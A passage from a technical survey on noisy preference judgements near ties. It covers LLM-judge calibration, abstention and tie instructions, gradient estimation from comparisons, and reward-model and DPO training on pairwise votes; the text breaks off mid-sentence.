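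Users thus abstain more when models are close, but their decisive votes are still too evenly split for soft abstention. Treat each model as an item and each vote as a question about which model is better. Even if a margin of 0.1 means a 60–40 split, the ratio for such a pair is at least 1/(0.6 − 0.4) = 5. It grows without limit as the split approaches 50–50, however many users declare a tie, because ties reduce the average squared score and the average aligned score by the same factor. (Users may have good reason to vote decisively, since two models of equal overall quality can give very different answers to a particular prompt.)

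People also differ in how readily they declare a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements, individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus ranking. The paper's interpretation is that excessive ties hide real differences. If so, those annotators were timid about stating a preference, but the same correlation could arise if less perceptive annotators found more pairs hard to judge.

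### Response times

Slow answers often indicate a close pair, and recording them costs almost nothing. In 2021 the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed that response times can reveal which option a person prefers without any assumption about the shape of the noise in their choices. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) works with the average choice divided by the average time. In the drift-diffusion model, with choices scored +1 for x and −1 for y, the formulas for accuracy and time give

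average choice / average time = mΔ/b.

This ratio is proportional to the gap however large the gap is, while the average choice alone levels off at ±1 on clear pairs. Response times therefore help most when the choices are nearly unanimous. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also found, from theory and data, that response times add information particularly when preferences are strong.

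Decision times add very little information near a tie. With the standard logistic curve, the average decision at a gap of 0.1 takes 99.9% as long as one at an exact tie. In this model, right and wrong answers to the same pair also take equally long on average, so a quick answer to a close pair deserves no more weight than a slow one. If a program converts times into confidence scores, some decisions at a tie will be quick by chance and receive high scores. The mean square of the scores then stays above zero while the signal vanishes, so the bound no longer holds.

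Real response times also depend on how fast a person works and how long a task takes to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore ranks comparisons by speed only within a group, such as one annotator's answers. On artificial data, the method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match the accuracy of learning from choices alone. Shuffling the times removed this gain, which shows that it came from the times. However, these times were simulated, and the language-model experiment measured preference strength by agreement between annotators instead.

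### The probability a model gives its verdict

A language model chooses each word from a probability distribution, so a judge that answers "A" or "B" also supplies a probability for each answer. Landesberg compared these token probabilities with the probabilities the judge stated when asked how likely A was to be better. The table groups 490 pairs by the probability of A and shows how often A was better according to the reference scores.

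| Range | Stated probability, average | A better | Token probability, average | A better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

Most token probabilities fell in the two outer groups, where the judge was heavily overconfident. Landesberg attributes this to token probabilities measuring the model's certainty about which letter to write, after it has in effect chosen an answer. The stated probabilities had a smaller average error, 0.12 compared with 0.27 for the token probabilities. But they were informative mainly at the extremes, and when the judge gave A about a 69% chance of being better, A was better less than half the time.

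These figures give a rough estimate of the ratio that C must exceed. For token probabilities, it is about 3.2 if the pairs divide equally between the outer groups, and 5.1 if they divide equally among all five. For stated probabilities, it is 1.1 and 1.5 under the same two assumptions. These estimates are averages over all gaps, so the ratio is probably higher for the closest pairs. Errors in the reference scores push the estimates up.

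*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* found that confidence barely distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. On one set of search results, the judge Gemma averaged 0.979 confidence when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. Judges' confidence exceeded 0.95 in both orders on about 75% of the pairs where their preference changed with the order of the passages. No recalibration formula could make such scores much more informative.

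Averaging the two orders helps with these contradictions. If the judge is more than 95% sure of A in one order and of B in the other, its average score lies between −0.05 and +0.05. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses this average to decide when a judge should abstain. It sets a confidence threshold on labelled pairs so that at most a chosen share of the accepted verdicts will be wrong. With a limit of 10%, the error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, and the method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods under the same limit.

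If 90% of the accepted verdicts were right at every gap, C would be 1.25. But the guarantee covers all accepted verdicts together, so many easy pairs could offset a high error rate on the few close pairs that pass the threshold. Order-averaging also leaves many close pairs with large scores. In Brocai and Becker's experiment, five of the six judges picked the same text in both orders on most of the closest passages.

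### Confidence read from inside the model

Classifiers trained on a judge's internal activations can supply confidence scores as well as verdicts. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to these activations, to predict whether a judge's verdict was right. On tasks with objectively correct answers, the probes outperformed every other method tested for all six judges.

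In September 2026, Mukherjee and Sitaram compared two signals for deciding when a judge should abstain, a probe and the output margin, which is how strongly the judge's output favours its verdict. They tested 50 judges on eight benchmarks. For each signal, they discarded the least confident pairs first, measured accuracy on the rest, and summarised accuracy across all possible cut-offs in one number. The table gives this number for five of the benchmarks, next to each method's accuracy without abstention. The verdicts in the second column average both orders.

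| Benchmark | Judge's verdict, all pairs | Abstaining by output margin | Probe, all pairs | Abstaining by probe confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 0.456 | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.822 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.684 | 0.744 | 0.840 | 0.921 |
| MT-Bench | 0.697 | 0.780 | 0.739 | 0.823 |
| JudgeBench | 0.545 | 0.567 | 0.540 | 0.555 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.582 | 0.622 | 0.563 | 0.592 |

On LLMBar, where the worse answers look better, skipping pairs with small output margins made results slightly worse, because judges were most confident where appearances misled them. The probe's score was 0.391 higher, but about 0.30 of that comes from its better verdicts rather than from choosing better which pairs to skip. On MT-Bench, the probe and the output margin raised accuracy by nearly the same amount, and on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF the output margin did slightly better.

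The probe therefore mainly corrects a bias towards superficial features, which is a different problem from near-tie noise. The benchmarks don't record the gap, so the results don't show whether the probe's confidence falls on close pairs. In a separate test, reading the internal activity reduced calibration error (the average difference between confidence and accuracy) from 0.405 to 0.262, which is still large.

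*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) improves calibration by having another model combine several judges' evaluations. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) recommends keeping weak judges on a panel if labelled pairs are available for calibration. Calibration can correct or even reverse a stable bias, and the judges' disagreements can mark uncertain pairs, so the panel can express low confidence even when no single judge does.

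### Permission to declare a tie

A judge may rarely declare a tie even when allowed to. Landesberg's prompt let GPT-5 answer with a tie, but GPT-5 did so on only 3.9% of 7,000 pairs. If we treat its verdicts as hard votes, its 66.3% accuracy on small gaps implies a ratio of about 3.1, compared with 1.1 on large gaps.

The instructions that accompany the option matter a great deal. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash pairs of answers with the same correct conclusion. In 100 "moderate" pairs, one answer omitted or weakened a necessary step in the evidence, and two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91. In 100 "soft" pairs, one answer was only slightly more specific, and at least one annotator declared a tie in 96. The weaker answer always carried source labels or similar decoration.

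When asked simply for the better answer, GPT-5.5 picked the weaker, decorated one in 50.5% of the soft pairs. When instructed to ignore citations or to put correctness first, all three judges declared ties on 96% to 100% of the soft pairs. Suitable instructions therefore turned overconfident errors into abstentions on these pairs.

The correctness-first prompt also led two of the judges to declare many ties. On the moderate pairs, Claude picked the better answer in 71.5% of comparisons and declared a tie in 28.5%, while DeepSeek's figures were 79% and 21%. Neither made more than a few wrong choices, so their ratios were close to 1, but the ties lowered their signals. When the results from both orders were combined, Claude tied 42 of the 100 moderate pairs and DeepSeek tied 33. Annotators had called a tie on only 5 of Claude's 42 and 5 of DeepSeek's 33. The strictest prompt reduced GPT-5.5's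 correct choices to 2%. The judges ran at temperature zero, so repeating the comparisons would probably not have recovered the correct choices lost to ties.

A milder prompt may avoid both failures. On 50 pairs of answers to financial questions, where one answer skipped a step in the calculation, judges told to assess quality but ignore citations still chose the better answer at least 88% of the time. Alternatively, the model can first rewrite both answers as plain records, which remove the decoration but still show which steps are missing, and then compare the records. This raised the three judges' accuracy on the moderate pairs to 97–100%, at more than five times the cost. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may do part of the judging, since it explicitly records missing support.

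These prompts also specify which differences count. A judge told to consider only correctness will call two correct answers equal, so its ties partly reflect a narrower definition of quality rather than doubt.

### Data for estimating C

To estimate C for a judge, one needs its confidence scores on pairs whose gaps have been measured by other people or tests. One groups pairs with similar gaps and, within each group, divides the average squared score by the average aligned score. If this ratio levels off as the gap Δ shrinks, its highest value is an estimate of C. If it keeps growing in proportion to 1/Δ, no C exists.

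The aligned score depends on knowing which item is really better, and on close pairs a single human vote is often wrong. But one can correct for this if two people vote on each pair. Let Y be one person's vote, +1 or −1, and let A be the share of pairs in the group on which the two people agree. If the people are equally accurate and all the errors are independent,

average aligned score = (average of R · Y) / √(2A − 1).

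Suppose people agree on 54.5% of the closest pairs, so the square root, √(2 × 0.545 − 1), is 0.3. If R · Y averages 0.03, the aligned score averages 0.03 / 0.3 = 0.1. If the squared score averages 0.4, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4.

The MultiPref dataset could supply such votes. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes it as 10,461 comparisons, each rated on a five-point scale by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. One could sort the pairs by gap using two of the ratings and apply the formula to the other two. Few alternatives exist, because many datasets have one rating per item or publish only averages. Human ratings are also coarse, so pairs rated as tied, like the equally graded essays that Brocai and Becker used, still have a range of small gaps.

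Even MultiPref is probably too small for the closest pairs. For the calibrated judge with a single noisy impression, measuring the aligned score at a gap of 0.1 with a standard error of a quarter of the score takes about 1,700 pairs whose order is known. With one human vote per pair and a correction factor of 0.3, it takes about 19,000. A study could use far fewer pairs by building them to have a known order, as Zhao and colleagues did, provided that the judge cannot tell how they were made.

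How pairs are selected also matters, because platforms often choose them based on earlier votes. Sargent and colleagues correct rankings for this with weights that would also work for C. They also prove that, unless the judge predicts people perfectly, a platform must keep choosing some pairs at random for its rankings to stay reliable.

Finally, the saving from soft abstention assumes that repeated scores on one pair are independent. Testing this requires several answers per pair with everything else fixed, including the prompt template, order and temperature, as in Yagubyan's definition of a judge's consistency. A judge could meet the condition on average over many pairs and still repeat the same confident mistake on some.

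## What near-tie noise reveals about gradients

Noise near a tie makes each comparison less reliable, but it also carries information that perfect answers lack. If a judge's accuracy depends on the gap, the judge's error rate indicates the size of the gap. An algorithm can use this to estimate the gradient of the objective up to a constant factor. The estimates include the gradient's relative length at different points, which cannot be learned from any number of exact comparisons. The number of noisy comparisons needed is large, growing with the square of the dimension and the third or fourth power of the required accuracy.

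### What exact answers leave out

An oracle that never errs gives the same answers for f as for 2f, since doubling every value leaves the order unchanged. Chen and colleagues use the functions z and 2z, whose slopes are 1 and 2, to show how this limits gradient estimation. Any method that relies on exact comparisons receives the same answers for both functions, so its slope estimate g has the same distribution for both. Since (g − 1)² + (g − 2)² is at least 1/2 for every g, the mean squared error is at least 1/4 for at least one of the two functions, however many comparisons the method makes.

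Exact answers reveal the gradient's direction in few comparisons. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons*, find the direction to accuracy ε with on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons and prove that no method can improve on that order. The basic step takes one comparison. If x + hv is no better than x, where v has length 1 and h = 2η/L, then the slope of f along v is at least −η. To test a proposed direction, about 3,500 comparisons are enough in any dimension to tell, with probability at least 2/3, whether it is within ε of the true direction or more than 2ε away.

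Both methods need a lower bound on the gradient's length to choose h, because the curvature of f can determine the comparison's result where the gradient is very short. Exact comparisons cannot supply that bound. They also cannot show whether a point is ε-stationary, because they give the same answers for f and 2f, and a point can be ε-stationary for f but not for 2f.

Under a smooth link, f and 2f produce different answer probabilities. For example, if a pair has a gap of 0.1 under f, the standard logistic judge is right 52.5% of the time. Under 2f, the gap is 0.2 and the judge is right 55.0% of the time.

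### The comparison gradient

Hold x fixed, move a second point y away from it, and record how the probability that the oracle prefers x changes. At y = x this probability is 1/2. Chen and colleagues define the comparison gradient G(x) as the gradient of the probability with respect to y, evaluated at y = x. With a smooth link, the probability is σ(f(y) − f(x)), so the chain rule gives

G(x) = σ′(0) · ∇f(x) = γ∇f(x).

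If the algorithm moves a short distance h in the direction v, the oracle prefers the new point with probability about 1/2 − h·G(x)·v. The best direction is −G(x), where the probability is about 1/2 + h‖G(x)‖. With ‖G(x)‖ = 0.01, even the best step of length 0.1 wins about 50.1% of comparisons. Wherever f has a slope, neither an exact oracle nor one with a uniform margin has a comparison gradient, because the probability jumps away from 1/2 as soon as y leaves x.

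Comparisons alone cannot determine γ. Suppose one judge has objective f and link σ(t), and another has objective 2f and the flatter link σ(t/2). On a pair with gap Δ under f, the second judge sees a gap of 2Δ and answers with probability σ(2Δ/2) = σ(Δ), the same as the first judge. This holds for every pair, so no set of comparisons can distinguish a sensitive judge of a shallow objective from a noisy judge of a steep one. Distinguishing them requires outside information, such as the true gap for one pair.

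The unknown factor γ does little harm to a method that follows the gradient, because a step of αG is a step of αγ∇f, so γ only rescales the step size. γ matters more for deciding when to stop. Chen and colleagues call a point ε-stationary with respect to comparisons if ‖G(x)‖ ≤ ε, which means that ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε/γ. For ε = 0.01 and the standard logistic link, the norm of the true gradient is at most 0.04. For a judge whose link is a hundred times flatter, it could be as large as 4. One cannot tell from the judge's answers whether a point passes this test because f is nearly flat there or because the judge is poor.

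### Two judges who disagree

When exact answers come from several judges, they may not reveal even the direction of the gradient. In an example by Chen and colleagues, each question goes to one of two judges with equal probability, and the aim is to minimise the average of their objectives. In the first problem the objectives are 3z and −z, with average z, so z should decrease. In the second they are z and −3z, with average −z, so z should increase. The answers can't distinguish the two problems, because in both the first judge always prefers the smaller z and the second judge the larger.

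If neither judge makes mistakes, the two problems produce identical answers, because in both the first judge always prefers the smaller z and the second the larger. Knowing which judge gave each answer would not help tell the problems apart. Any method that outputs a direction is therefore wrong at least half the time on one of them. Saha, Koren and Mansour had already used the same idea to show that exact comparisons may not determine the minimum of an average.

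Gap-dependent noise makes the problems distinguishable, because the judge with the steeper objective makes fewer mistakes. The table shows how often a randomly chosen judge prefers z = 0 to a second point if both judges follow the standard logistic link. The last column gives the number of votes that is enough, by the majority-vote bound, to identify the right direction with 95% certainty.

| Second point | First problem (3z and −z) | Second problem (z and −3z) | If neither judge errs | Votes needed |
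|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 50% | 2,400 |
| 1 | 61.1% | 38.9% | 50% | 120 |
| 10 | 50.002% | 49.998% | 50% | 2.9 billion |

At a distance of 10, both judges almost never err, and their votes nearly cancel. The useful information comes from pairs close enough that judges get them wrong fairly often.

This works because the comparison gradient of a group is the average of its members' comparison gradients. It equals γ times the gradient of the average objective only if γ is the same for everyone, which Chen and colleagues assume, although the rest of the link may vary. If the slopes are γ₁ and γ₂, the comparison gradient in the first problem is (3γ₁ − γ₂)/2. With γ₁ = 0.05 and γ₂ = 0.25, that is −0.05, although the average objective has gradient 1, and the method moves the wrong way. In effect, it treats a judge's consistency as a sign of how much the judge cares. (Fitting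 a reward model to pooled votes raises the same issue.)

The next table summarises what comparisons can identify under each guarantee.

| Guarantee about the oracle | One objective | Average over judges who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or uniform-margin | the gradient's direction | possibly not even the direction |
| Smooth link, γ unknown | γ∇f | γ times the average gradient, if all judges share γ |
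| Smooth link, γ known | ∇f | the average gradient, if all judges share γ |

### Estimating the comparison gradient

The estimator that Chen and colleagues propose is simple. It draws a random direction u of length 1, asks the oracle to compare x with x + hu, and sets C to +1 if the oracle prefers x and −1 if it prefers x + hu. It then averages the vectors

(d / 2h) · C · u

over T comparisons, each with a new direction.

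The factor d/(2h) scales the average of C·u to match G(x). For short distances, the probability of preferring x is about 1/2 + h·G(x)·u, so C averages about 2h·G(x)·u. A random direction has on average 1/d of its squared length along any one axis, so the average of (G(x)·u)u over all directions is G(x)/d. The average of C·u is therefore about 2h·G(x)/d, and multiplying by d/(2h) gives G(x).

The estimator doesn't use γ or the shape of the link, and each vote can come from a different judge. It also never repeats a comparison, so it still works with judges who would always give the same answer to the same comparison, as long as their errors on different pairs are independent and follow the link on average.

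### How far apart to place the points

Halving the distance h halves the estimator's bias but quadruples its variance. Averaged over directions, the estimator gives the mean gradient of the comparison probability over a ball of radius h around x, not the gradient at x. If f has smoothness constant L, the resulting bias is at most about γLh, plus a smaller term of order h² from the link's curvature. Each vector in the average has length d/(2h) whatever the oracle answers, so the variance of the average is at most d²/(4h²T).

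The table shows both errors for d = 10, L = 1, γ = 1/4 and 62,500 comparisons, omitting the term from the link function's curvature.

| Distance h | Bias, at most | Standard deviation, at most | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

For a combined error of ε, h should be proportional to ε/(γL). Substituting this into the variance gives a total of order

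γ²L²d²/ε⁴

comparisons. Reducing the error in the table from 0.1 to 0.05 would take about a million comparisons instead of 62,500.

If the second derivatives of f also change gradually, the errors on opposite sides of x nearly cancel and the bias is only of order h². The algorithm can then use a longer distance, with h proportional to √ε, which reduces the total to order d²/ε³. Chen and colleagues note that noisy function values require the same orders.

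The distance can also increase the regret directly. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same estimator when the convex objective may change every round and the loss at both compared points counts towards the regret. The method compares x + hu with x − hu and assumes γ is known. Over T rounds, noise in the estimates adds regret of order d√T/h, while bias and the distance from x to the compared points add regret of order hT. For a fixed d, the best h shrinks as T^(−1/4), and the total regret grows as T^(3/4). Another version of the method reduces this to about √T when the objectives are smooth and strongly convex.

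### Why no estimator needs fewer comparisons

Chen and colleagues prove that d²/ε⁴ and d²/ε³ are the best possible orders. Their proof uses objectives of the form

f(z) = θ·(z − x) / (1 + ‖z − x‖²/r²).

Near x, this function is approximately linear with gradient θ. Farther away it returns towards its value at x, so the gap between any two points is at most ‖θ‖r. If ‖θ‖ and r are both small, every pair is nearly tied, and comparing distant points, which helped with a perfectly symmetric bowl, does not help here.

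One vote on such a pair provides information of order γ²r² about θ, spread across all d coordinates. After T votes, the mean squared error in γθ is therefore at least of order d²/(r²T). A smaller r makes the problem harder, but smoothness limits how sharply the function can turn back, and therefore how small r can be. With gradients of order ε/γ, r must be at least of order ε/(γL), so an error of ε requires on the order of γ²L²d²/ε⁴ votes. If the second derivatives also change gradually, r² must be at least of order ε, and the requirement becomes d²/ε³. These bounds hold even when the link is known and each pair can be chosen based on earlier votes.

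The upper bounds also assume some limit on how steep f can be. On a very steep slope, the judge is nearly always right, so a slope of 1,000 is hard to tell from a slope of 2,000. Chen and colleagues show that without a limit, no fixed number of comparisons guarantees a finite worst-case error. Once its random choices are fixed, an estimator that receives T yes-or-no answers can return at most 2^T different values, and some slopes lie arbitrarily far from all of them. Methods that observe noisy gradients don't need this assumption.

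### From one gradient to a stationary point

To minimise f, Chen and colleagues repeatedly subtract α times the estimated comparison gradient from x. This method avoids the stall that occurs in the accept-or-reject search because α can shrink while h stays the same.

With one comparison per step, the estimate has squared length d²/(4h²), while the squared length of the true comparison gradient may be as small as ε². For the noise to average out, the step size α must be of order h²ε²/d². Each step then makes average progress of order αε², so the method needs on the order of 1/(αε²) steps, or d²/(h²ε⁴). With h proportional to ε, it takes on the order of d²/ε⁶ comparisons on average to reach a point that is ε-stationary with respect to comparisons. Smoother functions allow a larger h, which reduces the number to order d²/ε⁵.

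These numbers are large even for small problems. For d = 10, L = 1, γ = 1/4, ε = 0.1, gradients of norm at most 1 and a starting value that exceeds the minimum by 1, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 13 billion comparisons. The lower bounds in the previous subsection concern the gradient at a single point, so they do not rule out a method that reaches a stationary point with fewer comparisons.

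If f has kinks, G(x) may change abruptly, and comparisons near x give little information about G at x. In that case, Chen and colleagues estimate the average of G over a small neighbourhood, which takes on the order of d²/ε³ comparisons when the neighbourhood's size is fixed.

### Counting answers until one changes

An algorithm that knows the oracle's link function and noise scale can estimate the size of the gap. If the oracle follows the logistic link with temperature τ and prefers x to y with probability p, the gap is τ·ln(p/(1 − p)). The algorithm can repeat the query a fixed number of times, m, and replace p with the fraction of votes for x, but the estimate is infinite if all the votes agree. No other formula removes the bias completely, because the expected value of any estimate calculated from m votes is a polynomial in p, and ln(p/(1 − p)) is not.

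The method of Chayti and colleagues does not fix the number of votes. It repeats the comparison until the answer changes, counts the K equal answers before the change, and returns

± τ · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K),

with a plus sign if those answers favoured x. The sum in brackets is the K-th harmonic number.

Suppose τ = 0.5 and the oracle answers x, x, x, x, y. The run has length 4, so the estimate after five comparisons is 0.5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 1.04 in favour of x. If the next attempt gives y, x, the estimate is −0.5. Every estimate is at least τ in size, even at an exact tie. Near a tie, positive and negative estimates almost cancel, and their average is the gap.

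The average is exactly right because of the series

ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σ [p^m − (1 − p)^m] / m, summed over m = 1, 2, 3, …

Here p^m is the probability that the first m answers all favour x, and (1 − p)^m is the probability that they all favour y. Adding 1/m for each m where the first m answers all favour x, and subtracting 1/m for each m where they all favour y, therefore gives the correct average. The method can stop at the first answer that differs from the previous ones, because all later terms are zero.

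van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and efficient log-likelihood estimation with inverse binomial sampling*, apply an older version of the idea to models of human behaviour. They run a simulated participant until it gives the same response as the real one, and convert the number of attempts into an unbiased estimate of ln p, which is zero or minus a harmonic number. They compare a fixed number of attempts to losing a hundred bets in a row on a slot machine. The losses suggest a win rate below 1%, but not whether it is 0.1% or 0.01%, and on a logarithmic scale that difference is large. For the logistic link, the estimate from a run is the difference between two of theirs, one for ln p and one for ln(1 − p), calculated from the same answers.

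The expected number of comparisons per estimate is

1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p.

If the same pair is compared repeatedly until the judge has given both answers, the expected number of comparisons is 3 at a tie and grows roughly as e^(|Δ|/τ) on wide gaps, where the judge seldom changes its answer. If a judge always repeats its answer, as a language model without randomness may do, the procedure never ends.

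### The best gap-to-noise ratio and the price of comparisons

Short query distances produce small gaps, which the noise obscures, and long distances produce long runs. Chayti and colleagues measured the combined effect in simulations with 200,000 estimates per row. The third column divides the mean square of the estimates by the square of the gap. Multiplying this ratio by the number of comparisons gives the last column, which measures how many comparisons it takes to estimate a gradient to a given accuracy.

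| Gap divided by τ | Comparisons per estimate | Mean square / gap² | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.06 | 34.95 | 107.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 9.41 | 30.6 |
| 1 | 4.09 | 3.06 | 12.5 |
| 1.5 | 5.69 | 1.88 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 8.51 | 1.48 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 21.17 | 1.20 | 25.4 |

Comparisons are most efficient when the gap is about 1.5τ, where the judge is right about 82% of the time. Chayti and colleagues therefore choose the query distance so that the largest possible gap is at most about 1.5τ. Most gaps are much smaller than this maximum, because a random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

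For the same reason, estimating a gradient in high dimensions takes more comparisons than function values. The method multiplies the estimated gap between x + hu and x − hu by (d/2h)·u. An exact gap in a random direction is typically only 1/√d of its maximum, so with exact values the mean square of the gradient estimate grows as d rather than d². Near a tie, a gap estimated from comparisons has an error of about 1.5τ in every direction, so the mean square grows as d². When Chayti and colleagues increased d from 25 to 769 at a fixed temperature, the mean square grew 951-fold, close to the 946-fold growth of d².

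Their main result concerns functions with kinks. For such functions the gradient may be long even next to the minimum, as with |z|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. They therefore look for a point where some weighted average of the gradients within distance δ has length at most ε. Let κ be the largest gap that the method could encounter, divided by τ. For small κ, the method needs on the order of

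d²L²F / (κ²δε³)

comparisons, where L now limits the slope of f and F is the possible decrease from the starting value. The best method for function values needs dL²F/(δε³), so comparisons cost an extra factor of about d/κ². That method assumes that the noise is the same at both points of a pair and largely cancels. With independent noise at each point, function values also require a number of evaluations that grows as d².

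If f is smooth, δ can be proportional to ε. At a fixed temperature, κ is then also proportional to ε, and the total is again of order d²/ε⁶. Chayti and colleagues also prove that when d is large, any method needs at least order d²τ²/(ε²δ²) comparisons, even if it knows the link. This lower bound matches their upper bound in d and τ but is smaller by a factor of F/(δε).

Their experiments show how much the query distance can affect the error. They trained a small neural network with 49 parameters on data about diabetes patients, using 200,000 simulated comparisons. When the judge was nearly noiseless and the distance didn't depend on the temperature, each estimate took about 30,000 comparisons, so the search made only seven steps and the error stayed at 1.05. Shortening the distance to keep κ at 1.5 reduced the error to between 0.63 and 0.66.

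The method needs the temperature τ, which comparisons alone do not determine, but a moderately wrong value had little effect. Using twice or half the true τ changed the final error by at most 0.1.

The experiments show no practical advantage from an unbiased estimate. On the same task, with each method tuned separately, two versions of the run-length method reached errors of 0.503 and 0.518. A biased estimate from a fixed number of votes reached 0.509, and a method that ignored the size of the gap and stepped away from the losing point reached 0.493. Chayti and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from differences below about 0.02. On a second test function, these four methods reduced the gradient's length to between 0.23 and 0.39, while two searches that accepted or rejected candidates by majority vote stopped above 1.1.

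## Training reward models and policies on noisy preferences

Developers who train language models on preferences usually collect only one or a few answers per pair, so they can't settle close pairs by repeated voting. Instead, they fit one function to many thousands of answers and rely on the errors averaging out across pairs. Near ties are useful for this because, under the logistic link, an answer carries the most information about the size of a gap when the gap is zero. Very wide gaps are hard to measure because the judge is almost always right, whatever their exact size.

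### Fitting a reward model

Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for a response y to a prompt x. Training minimises the average over all comparisons of

−ln σ(t), where t = r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)

and σ is the standard logistic link. Each training step widens the difference t by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(t). That factor is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the model already favours the winner by 3, and 0.95 when it favours the loser by 3. A wrong label on an easy pair therefore pulls the scores about twice as hard as a wrong label on a near tie.

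If one response wins a share q of many votes on a pair, the loss is smallest when its score exceeds the other's by ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 0.41 for a 60–40 split. With a single vote, the loss keeps falling as the winner's score rises further above the loser's. The need to fit other pairs with the same parameters limits this difference.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, which fitted scores for 130 models to 1.7 million votes, or about 26,000 matches per model. In reward modeling, each response typically appears in one comparison, so there are only N/2 comparisons for N responses. That is too few for any method to estimate a separate score for each response, so the reward model has to predict scores from features of the text.

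A reward model's predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt does not change them. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behaviour of the policy trained on it, rather than treating its raw scores as absolute values.

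### Skipping the reward model

A policy is a language model viewed as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses. In the usual second stage of training, the policy learns to produce responses with high reward while staying close to the starting model, π_ref. It maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λ ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where λ (usually written β in this literature) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x, y)/λ). Taking logarithms and subtracting one response from another gives

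r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = λ [ ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − ln( π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x) ) ].

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, substitutes the right-hand side for t in the logistic loss. The policy then learns directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

A small λ makes the policy sensitive to errors on close pairs. Suppose λ = 0.1 and people prefer y to y′ 60% of the time. The ideal policy then multiplies the odds of producing y instead of y′ by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. For a 50–50 pair, it leaves the odds unchanged. But if such a pair gets only one vote and y wins, that pair's loss doesn't limit how far the odds can grow. Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 warning by Azar and colleagues that DPO can overfit badly when every pair has one fixed label.

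### What one answer reveals about a gap

Fisher information measures how precisely a vote can determine an unknown quantity. For the gap t, it is the squared slope of the win probability divided by the variance of the vote. The slope of the logistic link is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), and so is the variance, so the information is also

σ(t)(1 − σ(t)).

After n votes, the standard error of the estimated gap is about one over the square root of n times this number. The table's fourth column gives the number of votes needed for a standard error of 0.1, and the fifth gives the number needed for 95% certainty under the majority-vote bound.

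| Gap t | Better item wins | Information about the gap | Votes to measure the gap | Votes to settle the order | Information about the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 | no order exists | 0 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.249 | 400 | 2,400 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 510 | 29 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.076 | 1,300 | 9 | 0.439 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 2,200 | 8 | 0.407 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 | 7 | 0.166 |

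A near tie gives the least information about which item is better but the most about the size of the gap, because the two tasks need different precision. When the gap is 0.1, 400 votes measure it to within about 0.1, so its sign remains in doubt. When the gap is 5, a few votes settle the order. But telling a gap of 5 from a gap of 6 means distinguishing one upset in 149 votes from one in 404, and most small samples contain no upsets.

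The last column is for a learner who knows the gaps only up to a common factor, for instance because the judge's temperature is unknown. The information about the logarithm of that factor is

t²σ(t)(1 − σ(t)).

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best gap t satisfies tρ = 2, where ρ = 2σ(t) − 1 is the signal. The solution is t ≈ 2.40, where the better item wins about 92% of the time. One vote at this gap is as informative as about 176 votes at a gap of 0.1.

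A reward model has to learn both the scale and the relative importance of different features, and each is easier to learn from a different kind of pair. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of errors and the length. If an answer with one extra error ties with an answer that is 200 words longer, the tie determines the ratio of the two weights, but not how strongly judges react to either feature. Near ties between dissimilar responses are therefore good for learning trade-offs, while pairs with a gap of about 2.4 are good for learning the scale.

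### Saturation and the range of rewards

The low information at wide gaps puts an exponential factor into guarantees for reward learning. In the setting that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao studied in 2023, the learner has a fixed dataset and the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. If no two responses differ in reward by more than R, the curvature of the logistic loss is at least

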